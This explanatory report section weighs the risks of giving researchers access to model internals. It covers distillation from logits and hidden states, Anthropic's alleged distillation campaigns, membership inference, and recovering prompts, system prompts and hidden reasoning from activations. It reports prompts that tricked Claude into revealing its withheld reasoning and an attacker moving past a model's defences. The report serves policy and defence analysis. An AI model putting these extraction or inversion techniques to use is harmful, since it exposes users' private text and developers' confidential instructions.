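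A student trained on hidden states learns to reproduce the list of numbers inside the teacher. The usual loss is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the two lists. Developers often divide each list by its vector length first, so that only the direction counts. If the teacher's hidden state is (3, 4) and the student's is (8, 6), the lengths are 5 and 10, the divided lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the loss is (0.04 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.04. Copiers usually add this loss to one of the other losses, because a student that matched a middle layer perfectly would still have to learn which words to write.

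### Why the number of bits is misleading

Hidden states appear to leak far more than text. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. The hidden state at a single layer, if it has 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits per token, nearly 4,000 times as much.

But most of those bits don't help a student model. The full logits for the same vocabulary would take up 1.6 million bits, about 24 times as many as the hidden state. The extra bits are redundant because the model computes the logits from the final hidden state alone. A hidden state also encodes the prompt, which the copier already has, and arbitrary details of how the network arranges its numbers, which another network could arrange differently and still write the same text.

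*Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026), for example, compared two models, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion weights, that were trained separately to recognise emotions. Their outputs were nearly identical, but their last-layer hidden states had visibly different patterns. The paper treats this difference as something useful to teach the smaller model, but the comparison also shows that the smaller model didn't need the larger one's hidden-state patterns to give nearly the same answers.

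The logits in that comparison contained little information beyond the text. On average, the larger model put 98% of its probability on its top token, and the next 19 tokens shared 1.6%. A student model that already gives the right token 98% probability gains only about 0.03 bits from seeing it. Emotion recognition is a narrow task, and a model writing an essay would spread its probability over more tokens.

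A copier can partly make up for such confident predictions by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the example's probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the less likely tokens count for more in training. Still, only a small part of the logits is useful. For each position, developers commonly store only the top 128 logits from a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and earlier research found that the exact cut-off makes little difference.

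### Fitting one network to another

Matching hidden states is harder than matching text because the original model and its copy usually have different shapes. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, Google DeepMind, 2026) shows how copiers deal with this.

Their teacher had 34 layers and a width of 2,560, while the larger of their two students had 26 layers and a width of 1,152. They paired the middle layers, so the student's layer 13 learned from the teacher's layer 17. To compare lists of different lengths, they trained an extra component called a regressor along with the student and used it only during training. In its simplest form, the regressor is a table of about 2.9 million weights that converts the student's 1,152 numbers into 2,560. They also rescaled the lists, because the numbers grew through the layers and the teacher's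 were much larger than the student's.

Hidden states and logits are also harder to copy from when the two models use different tokenisers. If the teacher splits "computation" into "com", "put" and "ation", and the student splits it into "comput" and "ation", the teacher has three hidden states for the word and the student has two. The copier could compare only the last piece of each word, but this discards some of the signal. Logits are also hard to compare, since the teacher scores tokens that the student may not have. Guigon and colleagues avoided these problems by giving both models the same vocabulary, but a rival with an existing model would have to handle them or start again with the teacher's tokeniser. Copying from text avoids them because the student's tokeniser can split the text again. The British government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, recommends converting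 the teacher's answers with the student's own vocabulary.

The volume of data is also a practical limit on copying. At two bytes per number, the hidden states of one teacher layer for 100 billion tokens would take up about 510 terabytes. Guigon and colleagues could produce that data on their own company's machines, but an outsider would have to download it from a service that keeps logs.

A service that returns only labelled features would give a copier much less information than one that returns raw hidden states. Suppose it reported the 50 most active of a million features, with each strength stored in 8 bits. Identifying one feature among a million takes about 20 bits, so each reading would hold at most 50 × 28 = 1,400 bits, about 2% of the raw hidden state. In the distillation literature, "feature-based" means training on any intermediate activations, so those results don't show what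 labelled features alone would achieve.

### What the experiments found

Training on hidden states goes back to FitNets, which Romero and colleagues introduced in 2014 for image-recognition networks. They first trained the student's middle layers to match the teacher's, then trained the whole student on the teacher's outputs. Researchers later applied versions of this to language models such as BERT, and many reported gains. Most of those models process text but don't generate it, so they are a poor guide to chatbots.

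Guigon and colleagues ran the most careful recent test on language models. Their teacher had 3.4 billion weights, and their students had 123 million and 735 million. They trained the students from scratch on up to 168 billion tokens of web text, using the same amount of computation for each method. Because the methods needed almost the same computation per token, the students also trained on nearly equal amounts of data.

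The table gives the larger student's error rates on five multiple-choice or word-prediction tests, with each method at its best settings. Lower is better.

| Training signal | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | WinoGrande | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only, no teacher | 44.0% | 26.1% | 41.6% | 42.3% | 44.5% |
| Teacher's logits | 42.8% | 25.6% | 40.2% | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| Logits and hidden states together | 43.0% | 25.1% | 41.5% | 40.5% | 42.5% |
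| Hidden states first, then logits | 42.6% | 26.1% | 40.9% | 40.4% | 42.8% |
| The teacher itself | 31.9% | 22.5% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 37.7% |

The teacher's logits helped on every test. Adding hidden states made results slightly better on some tests and slightly worse on others. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, a student trained without the teacher scored 12.1 points below it. Logits narrowed that gap by 1.2 points, and the best method with hidden states narrowed it by 1.4.

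Training first on hidden states gave a small but consistent improvement in predicting held-out web text. Most of the improvement appeared at settings where training on logits worked badly, so choosing better settings could probably have achieved as much. Guigon and colleagues suspect that the larger gains in many earlier studies came partly from less careful tuning of the competing method.

Two smaller experiments found clearer benefits. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, as the teacher. Students trained on both logits and hidden states did 2–3% better on HellaSwag than students trained on logits alone. Both kinds did 4–9% better than students trained without the teacher. However, the researchers built each student by copying some of the teacher's layers, which someone could do with a closed model only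 if they already had its weights. Because of this copying, the student and teacher had the same width, vocabulary and internal arrangement before training began.

*DistillLens* (2026) used the logit lens, a technique that converts intermediate hidden states into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. The student learns to match those probabilities instead of the raw hidden states. For a GPT-2 student with 120 million weights, matching five intermediate layers raised the average score for overlap with reference answers from 17.56 to 21.12, while matching a single layer raised it to 20.62. The five-layer gain of about a fifth is the strongest result for hidden states here, but the student is tiny by current standards.

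The evidence is mixed. Hidden states sometimes help, but usually by a few percent, far less than the 4,000-fold difference in raw size. None of the three studies tested the situation developers worry about most. Such a test would collect a frontier model's answers to the same limited set of prompts as text, logits or hidden states, and train a competitive student on each. Guigon and colleagues' baseline was ordinary web text, not text the teacher had written, and their students saw far more tokens than a research service would supply. Hidden states might matter more when prompts are scarce, but this remains untested for frontier models.

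### Copying through ordinary accounts

Rivals already seem able to collect a model's text output on a very large scale, however much access to hidden states would add. In 2025, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues note that the allegation concerned abuse of OpenAI's API, not a break-in. The US government said it was looking into the matter.

Anthropic made more detailed allegations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), saying that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it alleged larger campaigns by more companies, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the figures. All the figures in the table are Anthropic's allegations.

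| Accused company | When Anthropic made the claim | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not stated |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026 | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
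| DeepSeek | September 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September 2026 | Over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |

The alleged Alibaba campaign used more than 3,500 accounts and peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to train its Qwen models. According to the February statement, the companies reached Claude through resellers that replaced each banned account, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

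These figures come from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders can't check. The company also has a stake in the argument because it sells the product and has long supported limits on exporting advanced chips to China. It linked accounts to companies through internet addresses, payment methods and other traces, and said it had high confidence in the results. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not yet replied to its requests for comment.

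Nobody has shown publicly how much ability the companies gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic couldn't measure them precisely. The number of exchanges is therefore better evidence of how much the companies wanted Claude's outputs than of how well the copying worked.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

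The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1. The mistake doesn't disprove the wider claim, but it is a reason not to treat every detail as established.

The agencies advise AI companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share information with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Anthropic lists high volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts as signs of distillation, but interpretability researchers also often send thousands of near-identical sentences so that only one thing varies. A developer that altered its answers to such traffic could corrupt an approved experiment without the researcher knowing.

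### A research quota beside an industrial campaign

A vetted researcher allowed 1,000 prompts a day would need about 413 years to match the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, but only 150 days to match DeepSeek's 150,000, the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February statement. A quota generous enough for research could therefore support a small copying effort, even if the researcher received only text.

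*AI Insights* suggests that a narrow task needs even less data. It recommends starting with 2,000 to 5,000 prompts and says that a student trained for one well-defined job typically keeps 80% to 95% of the teacher's quality. But it warns that a student trained across many subjects may imitate the teacher only shallowly, producing plausible answers without expert precision. A researcher's quota could be enough to copy how a model sorts contracts, for example, but probably not its general ability. Any customer could buy the same 5,000 answers, although most developers forbid using them to train a rival model.

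Whether activations change this depends on how many text answers each prompt with activations is worth. If each bit of activation data were as useful as a bit of text, 5,000 prompts with one layer of hidden states would be worth about 20 million text-only prompts, more than all the exchanges in Anthropic's February statement. The experiments don't support a figure that high. If activations cut the number of prompts needed tenfold, as gradients did for Milli and colleagues' larger image classifiers, the 5,000 prompts would be worth 50,000, a third of the exchanges in the smallest alleged campaign. Nobody has shown such a reduction for language models.

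A company that already collects millions of answers through resellers would therefore gain little from one researcher's activations, and would have to solve the problems of width, layers and tokenisers to use them. But if a service allows unlimited prompts and returns raw hidden states in bulk, a researcher could collect data on the scale that Guigon and colleagues used, and the developer would be relying on the gains from hidden states staying small.

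RUSI's high rating for theft through read access is consistent with this, because it reflects direct copying of weights and designs rather than distillation. Hurel and colleagues also suggest that contracts ban "distillation-style" logging during an evaluation. That wording could prohibit ordinary interpretability work, since training a probe means saving activations. A ban on using the saved data to train a competing model would address the concern more directly.

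Copiers might still want research accounts as a way to gain access. Anthropic says that education accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes are the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts, and that it has strengthened its checks on them. Such a copier would mainly care about getting an account, and would probably use it to collect text first.

### Reasoning that customers don't see

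Activations could make copying much easier when they contain information the developer withholds from customers. For example, Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of Claude's chain of thought. Training on the full reasoning teaches a student model the intermediate steps as well as the answer, which *AI Insights* says can work well for mathematics and logic.

Cadena 3's *Informe de Anthropic revela ataques de destilación por parte de empresas chinas*, a report on Anthropic's September claims, describes copying campaigns whose prompts tricked Claude into revealing its reasoning directly. Alibaba allegedly added the same instruction to every request for this purpose, which also helped Anthropic link the accounts. Infobae adds that Zhipu first targeted Anthropic's stronger Fable model, found its defences harder to get past, and moved to Opus 4.6. If these reports are right, the defences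 do make copying harder, and a research service that bypassed them to provide hidden reasoning would be more useful to a copier than the same service without it.

A service that gives researchers access to activations could accidentally expose reasoning that Anthropic withholds. If it recorded activations while the model was reasoning, the researcher would receive hidden states for every withheld token. Someone who also had the last layer's weights could turn the final hidden states into probabilities for each next token and recover much of the reasoning, so hiding the text would protect very little. The activations would reveal no additional reasoning to an evaluator who already receives the raw chain of thought, as Charnock and colleagues recommend even at their lowest access level.

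Access before release creates a copying risk even without activations. Anthropic says that when it launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival that values new models this highly would also value plain-text answers from a model that no customer can buy yet. When an evaluator tests an unreleased model, limiting the number of prompts might therefore prevent more copying than withholding activations would.

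Most interpretability work can avoid exposing hidden reasoning. A researcher studying how a model represents grammar or honesty can record activations while the model processes fixed sentences and generates no text. Researchers who study the reasoning need activations recorded while the model reasons, and the developer would have to protect these as carefully as the reasoning text it withholds.

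## Can internals expose training data or someone's input?

Besides hidden reasoning, a model's internal values might reveal what customers type or the model's training data, which can include medical notes and copyrighted books. Researchers study two ways of getting at this text. Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in the training data. Input reconstruction means recovering the text someone gave a model from its internal values.

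### Whose text is it?

An attacker who uses membership inference already has the text and learns only whether the developer trained on it. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who confirmed that a particular record was in the training data would learn that patient's diagnosis. With a chatbot trained on much of the web, the attack more often exposes the developer's sources, which the developer may want to keep secret. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, say that membership is usually not a serious privacy risk by itself, and that researchers use membership inference mainly to measure how much a model leaks.

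Input reconstruction tells a researcher nothing if the researcher wrote the prompt. It matters when the activations come from text that somebody else wrote or that the developer meant to hide:

- A developer shares activations recorded from customers' conversations, perhaps so that researchers can study real misuse.
- A company builds a product on the model and puts confidential instructions in the system prompt, and the research service records activations for those instructions too.
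- The model writes reasoning that the developer withholds from users.
- A thief copies a researcher's saved activations and recovers the prompts behind them, which might include interview transcripts or patients' messages.

### Guessing membership from the loss

The usual test for whether a text was in the training data (a membership test) uses the model's loss on the text, which is the average of −log(probability) over its tokens. Training lowers the loss on the texts in the training data, so a surprisingly low loss is a sign that the text was one of them.

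The difficulty is deciding what counts as surprising. A common phrase such as "thank you for your time" has a low loss in every model. A good test compares the text's loss with the loss expected from similar models trained without it. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, turned this comparison into a probability. In simplified form,

chance of membership = σ((expected loss − actual loss) ÷ T + log(λ ÷ (1 − λ)))

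where σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u)), λ is the share of candidate texts that are members, and T measures how much randomness there is in training. Suppose the expected loss is 2.4, the actual loss is 2.0 and T is 0.2. If half the candidates are members, the second term is zero and the chance is σ(2), or about 88%.

Usually far fewer than half of the texts an attacker tests were in the training data. Suppose an attacker has a million candidate texts, of which 1,000 were in the training data, and a test that correctly flags 10% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 100 texts that were in the training data and 9,990 that were not, so only about 1% of the flagged texts are training data. Such a test is poor for sorting a large pile of documents, but more useful for checking a single text that the attacker already has strong reasons to suspect was in the training data.

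To compute the loss, an attacker needs the probability the model gave each token of the text. Customers who see only the model's output can't get these probabilities, and some services return scores for only a few of the most likely tokens. A researcher with full logits can calculate the loss of any text exactly. So logits may account for much of the advantage research access gives in membership inference, even without activations or gradients.

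### Do gradients add anything to the loss?

Sablayrolles and colleagues argued that they don't. They assumed that the chance of training ending with a particular set of weights depends only on the total loss on the training data:

chance of weights ∝ e^(−total training loss ÷ T)

To test whether a text was in the training data, the attacker compares this chance with and without that text in the data. The losses on all the other texts cancel out, leaving the loss on the text itself and a correction for how well typical weights would do on it, which is the expected loss in the formula above. The weights affect the answer only through the loss, so an attacker who knows the loss would gain nothing from seeing them.

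Suri and colleagues reject the assumption because developers train with stochastic gradient descent, which takes fixed-size steps on small random batches of data. They show that under this kind of training, the chance of reaching a set of weights also depends on the gradients and on how sharply the loss curves around the final weights. The best possible test would need both, and computing them requires the weights.

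In the toy network, gradients can distinguish two records that a loss test can't. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 10 where the right answer is 11, and inputs of 1 and 1 give 4 where the right answer is 5, so both records have a loss of 1. The gradients of the loss with respect to the three weights are (−8, −4, −10) and (−4, −4, −4), with lengths of about 13.4 and 6.9. A training step on the first record would therefore move the weights about twice as far. Suri and colleagues' test uses this kind of information, along with whether the record pushes the weights in the same direction as the rest of the training data.

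The table compares this test with others on one of the small classifiers tested, which sorts shopping records into 100 categories. AUC is the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Access | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | Loss | 0.531 | 0.97% | 0.00% |
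| SIF, an earlier test using gradients and curvature | Weights | 0.531 | 0.97% | 0.10% |
| LiRA, which compares the loss with that of many reference models | Loss | 0.644 | 4.70% | 0.98% |
| Suri and colleagues' test | Weights and all other training records | 0.703 | 13.69% | 7.52% |

At a 0.1% false positive rate, both tests would wrongly flag 999 of the million candidates. LiRA would correctly flag about 10 members, while Suri and colleagues' test would correctly flag 75. That is a real improvement, but 93% of the texts flagged by Suri and colleagues' test would still be non-members.

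An outside researcher could hardly use this test on a frontier model. It requires knowing every other record in the training data, and Suri and colleagues report that relaxing this requirement severely weakens the test. It also requires the curvature, a table with one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, that table would have 4.9 × 10²¹ entries, and the approximations that avoid storing it are still slow. The experiment used a much smaller model, a classifier with one hidden layer of 32 units.

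The gain was also uneven. LiRA did better than Suri and colleagues' test on handwritten digits (0.568 against 0.542) but slightly worse on pictures of clothing (0.578 against 0.594). SIF, which used the weights without knowing the other records, did no better than the loss alone on any of the three datasets. But knowledge of the other records doesn't explain the whole result. When Suri and colleagues gave a loss-based test that same knowledge on a smaller version of the shopping data, their own test still scored higher (0.791 against 0.737).

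So the theoretical claim that loss is always enough is probably wrong for models trained in the usual way. In practice, gradients have helped when the tester knows almost all the training data, which is much more likely for the developer's own privacy auditors than for a visiting researcher. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still describes tests based on outputs as nearly as effective as tests using the weights. It sets the weight-based tests aside partly because real attackers seldom have the weights, but that reason would not apply to a researcher with access to gradients.

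### Benchmarks that measured the wrong thing

An attacker might also use activations to infer whether a text was in the training data. They could train a probe to separate activations for texts known to be in the training data from activations for texts known to be outside it. This would require reliable examples of both, and many tests on language models have been flawed because they lacked them.

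Researchers often use dates as a shortcut for labelling which texts were in a model's training data. Texts from before the end of training count as members, and newer texts count as non-members. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that the two groups also differ in other ways, since newer texts mention new people, products and events. A probe trained on these labels could appear to detect membership when it has only learned to tell 2023 texts from 2025 texts. Several studies that used dates reported an AUC of about 0.8. According to Hayes and colleagues, the same kinds of test often barely beat guessing when researchers choose the members at random. They cite *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) among the works that showed this.

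Hayes and colleagues avoided the problem by training the models themselves, each on a random half of a large collection of web text. They then tested whether LiRA could tell which half a text came from. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each test. When they trained each model on a typical amount of text, with one pass through the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It didn't rise steadily with model size, and was only 0.553 for the model with 1 billion weights.

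More repetition made the test stronger. The AUC for a model with 140 million weights rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A document that appears many times in a developer's data may therefore be more exposed than these averages suggest. Longer texts and those that came late in training were also generally easier to detect.

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on what weaker and cheaper tests could achieve, which is reasonable for tests based on the loss. An outsider couldn't afford to train 128 copies of a frontier model and wouldn't know what data to train them on, so they would do worse than LiRA did. But the experiments used only the loss, so they can't show whether a test using activations or gradients would do better on a language model. They also didn't include any model near the size of current closed models.

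### Getting training text out of a model

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the text. Extraction is more harmful because it makes a model produce training text the attacker may never have seen. It can work through ordinary outputs. Researchers usually measure it by giving the model the opening of a training document and checking whether it continues with the real next words.

A model's loss on a text can be evidence that the text was in its training data, even when the text cannot realistically be extracted. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for a model with 140 million weights. Of these, 713 were in the training data, compared with 500 expected by chance. None could realistically be extracted by prompting the model with the text's first 50 tokens. For the easiest one, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing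 the right continuation once.

Internal access would help a little with measuring memorization. Someone who already has a document can use the logits to compute the probability that the model will produce its next 50 tokens, while a customer would have to generate hundreds of thousands of answers to estimate it. This helps an auditor but doesn't reveal a document the attacker lacks. Activations depend on the weights and the prompt and contain no separate store of training data, so a researcher who reads them for a sentence about the weather wouldn't find a file of medical notes. Steering could matter more if a developer relies on trained refusals to stop its model from reciting books, because steering can remove refusals in many open-weight models. The developer would then have to check the output of research sessions for recited text, as it might on the public service.

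### Recovering a text from one list of numbers

The evidence for input reconstruction is much stronger. Many companies store documents as embeddings, which search tools use to find passages with similar meanings. Here, an embedding is one list of numbers for a whole passage, rather than for a single token as earlier. People often treat these lists as anonymous because nobody can read them directly.

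Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that a text can often be recovered from its embedding. They trained one model to guess the text and a second to correct the guess by comparing its embedding with the target. After 50 rounds of correction, keeping several candidates at each round, they recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from the embeddings of GTR-base, a model for text search. They did this without seeing the embedding model's weights or gradients, only by sending it texts and reading the embeddings it returned. Embedding 5 million documents for training would have cost about $35 at OpenAI's prices.

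In a test on clinical notes with invented patient names, researchers recovered 89% of the full names, though they reconstructed only 26% of the notes word for word. So even a partial reconstruction can identify a patient.

Longer texts are harder to recover from an embedding because they have to fit into the same number of values. With an OpenAI embedding model, Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 60.9% of passages of up to 32 tokens, but only 8% of passages of up to 128 tokens. Activations don't have this limit, because a language model produces a separate list of values for every position at every layer, so a longer text produces more values.

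### Can two prompts produce the same activations?

If two prompts gave identical activations, nobody could tell from the activations which one the user had typed. It seems plausible that different prompts could do this, since many steps in a network discard information. In the toy network, for example, inputs of (1, 4) and (1, 5) both leave the hidden unit at 0.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost certainly produce different activations in standard transformer language models. A function is injective if it never gives the same result for two different inputs. The proof requires smooth internal functions, which rules out the toy network's replacement of negative totals with exactly zero, and it assumes that the weights start at random values and then go through ordinary training. Under these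 conditions, two prompts could share an activation only if the weights took special values that have zero probability of occurring, just as two darts thrown at random have zero probability of landing on exactly the same mathematical point.

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. The result doesn't extend to arbitrary lists of numbers. According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), transformers aren't strictly invertible because they can map different numerical inputs to the same output, but the paper treats them as invertible when the inputs are real language.

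Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for different prompts that produce the same activations. They compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no match in any of the models they tested. Under their theorem, the activations at the last position alone identify the whole prompt. This doesn't provide a quick way to recover the prompt, however, and they leave that problem to future work.

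### Recovering a prompt from every position

The search is much easier with activations from every position at one layer. Each activation depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it, so an attacker can work from left to right, running candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the recorded activation, then moving to the next position. Nikolaou and colleagues used gradients to choose which tokens to try, and on average tested less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per position in the two larger models. For GPT-2 Small, recovering a 20-token prompt took an average of 28 seconds on a single processor, compared with about 65 minutes when they tried tokens in random order.

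Nikolaou and colleagues had the model's weights, but the basic method needs only the ability to run chosen text through the same model and read its activations. Some research services would offer that access. Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and each request tests one candidate. An attacker trying tokens in random order would need an average of 64,000 requests to recover each token, which would take 64 days at 1,000 requests a day. Trying likely words first might be far faster. At 50 tries per token, the attacker would recover 20 tokens a day. The figure of 50 is an illustration, since they tested only random and gradient-guided orders, but a request limit alone may not protect a short secret.

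Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested longer prompts and larger models, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They name as a possible attacker a third-party safety auditor who has permission to read activations and secretly keeps them for later. Their main method for deep layers uses gradients to gradually adjust a blank input until the model's activations match the recorded ones, then picks the real tokens closest to the result.

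The method needs the weights, and its default setting is 50,000 steps. At 1,000 requests a day, that would take 50 days per text, even if a service allowed gradient requests on arbitrary embeddings. Dong and colleagues ran it on their own machines, where no such limit applied.

They also tested attackers who lacked the closed model's weights and instead used the known open-weight model it came from. This worked poorly, with a token match score (F1) below 44% in every test. A score of 100% means that the reconstruction contains all of the original's tokens and no others.

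Training a separate model to translate activations back into text worked better. The attacker sends their own prompts to the service, records the activations, and trains the model on the pairs. For long prompts, Dong and colleagues used fewer than 10,000 examples, which a researcher allowed 1,000 prompts a day could collect in about ten days. The approach depends on training prompts that resemble the victim's. It recovered medical conversations well after training on general text, but failed to produce meaningful reconstructions of long coding prompts.

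The table brings these results together. "Exact" means that the whole text came back without an error.

| Work | Internal values | Text length in tokens | Result | Weights needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | One embedding from GTR-base | 32 | 92% exact | No |
| Morris and colleagues | One embedding from OpenAI's ada-002 | Up to 128, average 81 | 8% exact | No |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Every position at one layer, GPT-2 Small | 20 | 100% exact | Yes |
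| Nikolaou and colleagues | Every position at one layer, compressed Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 100% exact | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues | Layer 2 of 32, Llama 2 7B | Up to 63 | 52.6% exact, F1 88.2% | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues | Layer 32 of 32, Llama 2 7B | Up to 63 | 4.0% exact, F1 56.0% | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues | Layer 16 of 32, Llama 3 8B | 4,112 (one prompt) | F1 86.9% | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues | Middle layer, Llama 3.1 8B | Average 26 | 61.4% exact, F1 96.9% | No |
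| Dong and colleagues | Middle layer, Llama 3.1 8B | Average 177 | 0% exact, F1 72.9% | No |

Measuring only exact recovery understates what an attacker learns from a long text. Dong and colleagues reconstructed a message about a family dispute with "friend" changed to "boyfriend" and stray symbols inserted, but a reader could still follow nearly the whole story. Deeper layers were generally harder to invert than shallow ones, but they still leaked information. Larger models were not clearly better protected. On Llama 3.3 70B, the method that uses the weights reached an F1 of 88.3% on mental-health messages, although it ran seven times slower than on the 8-billion-weight model.

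### What ordinary outputs already give away

A fair comparison includes attackers who can't see activations. Other researchers have trained models to guess a prompt from the logits or from the written answers. Dong and colleagues compared these methods with their own on the same short prompts to Llama 2. An existing method recovered 25.4% of prompts exactly from logits, with an F1 of 75.2%. Another recovered 16.2% exactly from written answers alone, with an F1 of 75.9%.

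Activations from layer 2 were clearly better than plain text, at 52.6%. At layer 16, in the middle of the network, Dong and colleagues recovered more prompts exactly (31.7%) but matched fewer tokens overall (69.1%) than with plain text, partly because words from other languages appeared in the reconstructions. Activations from the last layer did worse than plain text. With these methods, then, activations can be much better or worse than plain text for recovering short prompts, depending on the layer.

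The advantage of activations over written answers is much bigger for long prompts. When Dong and colleagues ran the method that uses written answers on the 384-token family message, it returned a single unrelated question about managing tension. An answer to a long message usually repeats little of it, whereas the activations carry traces of every token.

This matters most for system prompts. Attackers have already guessed them from models' written answers, which often echo the instructions. If a service returned activations for the positions of a long system prompt, an attacker could reconstruct nearly all of it. Leaving out those positions would remove the easiest route, but attention carries information from earlier positions into later ones. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, even the activation at the end of the researcher's own text identifies everything before it, including the hidden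 instructions. Nobody yet has an efficient way to recover long texts from that activation, but a developer can avoid the risk by running research sessions without a confidential system prompt.

### What noise and rounding do

Nikolaou and colleagues give a condition under which the method tolerates small errors in the recorded activation. It still recovers the right token at a position if the error is less than half the distance between the two closest activations that different tokens would produce there.

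Suppose that after a given opening, "doctor" would produce the activation (3, 4) and "nurse" would produce (3, 4.2). These are 0.2 apart, so if the error in the recorded activation is below 0.1, it is still closer to the right word's activation. Rounding to one decimal place changes neither activation, but rounding to whole numbers turns both into (3, 4), and the attacker can't tell which word it was.

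Among the 100,000 prompts, the two closest activations in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B were 0.129 apart. Rounding each of an activation's 4,096 numbers to three decimal places shifts the activation by at most 0.0005 × √4096, or 0.032. This is less than half of 0.129, so the rounded activation is still closer to the original than to any other prompt's activation. Much coarser rounding would break that guarantee but might still not stop the attack, because random errors spread over 4,096 numbers seldom push an activation towards one particular wrong candidate.

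Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in 4 or 8 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every prompt from models compressed to 4 bits, and Dong and colleagues found that compression had almost no effect on their attack. Compressing weights is different from rounding the activations a service returns, so these results are only indirect evidence about rounding activations.

Dong and colleagues also added noise to the activations and deleted random parts of them, but the model became useless before the attack failed. Deleting at least 70% of the values lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test nearly to the level of guessing, yet the reconstructions still resembled the originals. Noise added to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one input can affect a result, had the same drawback.

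This probably overstates the problem for research access. In those experiments, the model had to continue its computation from the damaged activations. A research service can run the model normally and add noise only to the copy it sends out, so the noise affects the researcher's measurements but not the model's answer. Morris and colleagues found a better trade-off in that kind of setting. A small amount of noise cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value and reduced search performance by about 2%. They call this a defence against naive attacks, since an attacker could train on noisy embeddings. Neither experiment tested how much noise a probe for deception or harmful intent could tolerate.

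### Logs and hidden reasoning

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores or sends activations is in effect handling the user's text and should follow the same data-protection rules. They contrast this with the data protection commissioner in Hamburg, Germany, who argued in 2024 that a model's weights don't constitute personal data. That argument concerned training data absorbed into the weights, whereas the activations from a customer's conversation are much closer to the conversation itself. Activations are therefore not anonymised just because a developer has removed the text from its logs. A developer that would need customers' consent to share the text should assume it needs consent to share the activations too.

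The same applies to activations recorded while a model writes hidden reasoning. The experiments above tested only prompts and stored passages, not generated reasoning, but the methods don't depend on whether a person or the model wrote the tokens. The reasoning is useful to someone training a copy of the model, and it may also repeat a customer's message or discuss the system prompt, so leaking it could expose other people's secrets along with the developer's.

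These problems don't arise when the researcher chooses the text, but they can in studies of real users. To measure how often a warning signal appears in customer traffic, a team doesn't need the raw activations, since the developer could run the team's probe on its own servers and return only a count.

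## How much risk is added when similar open-weight models exist?

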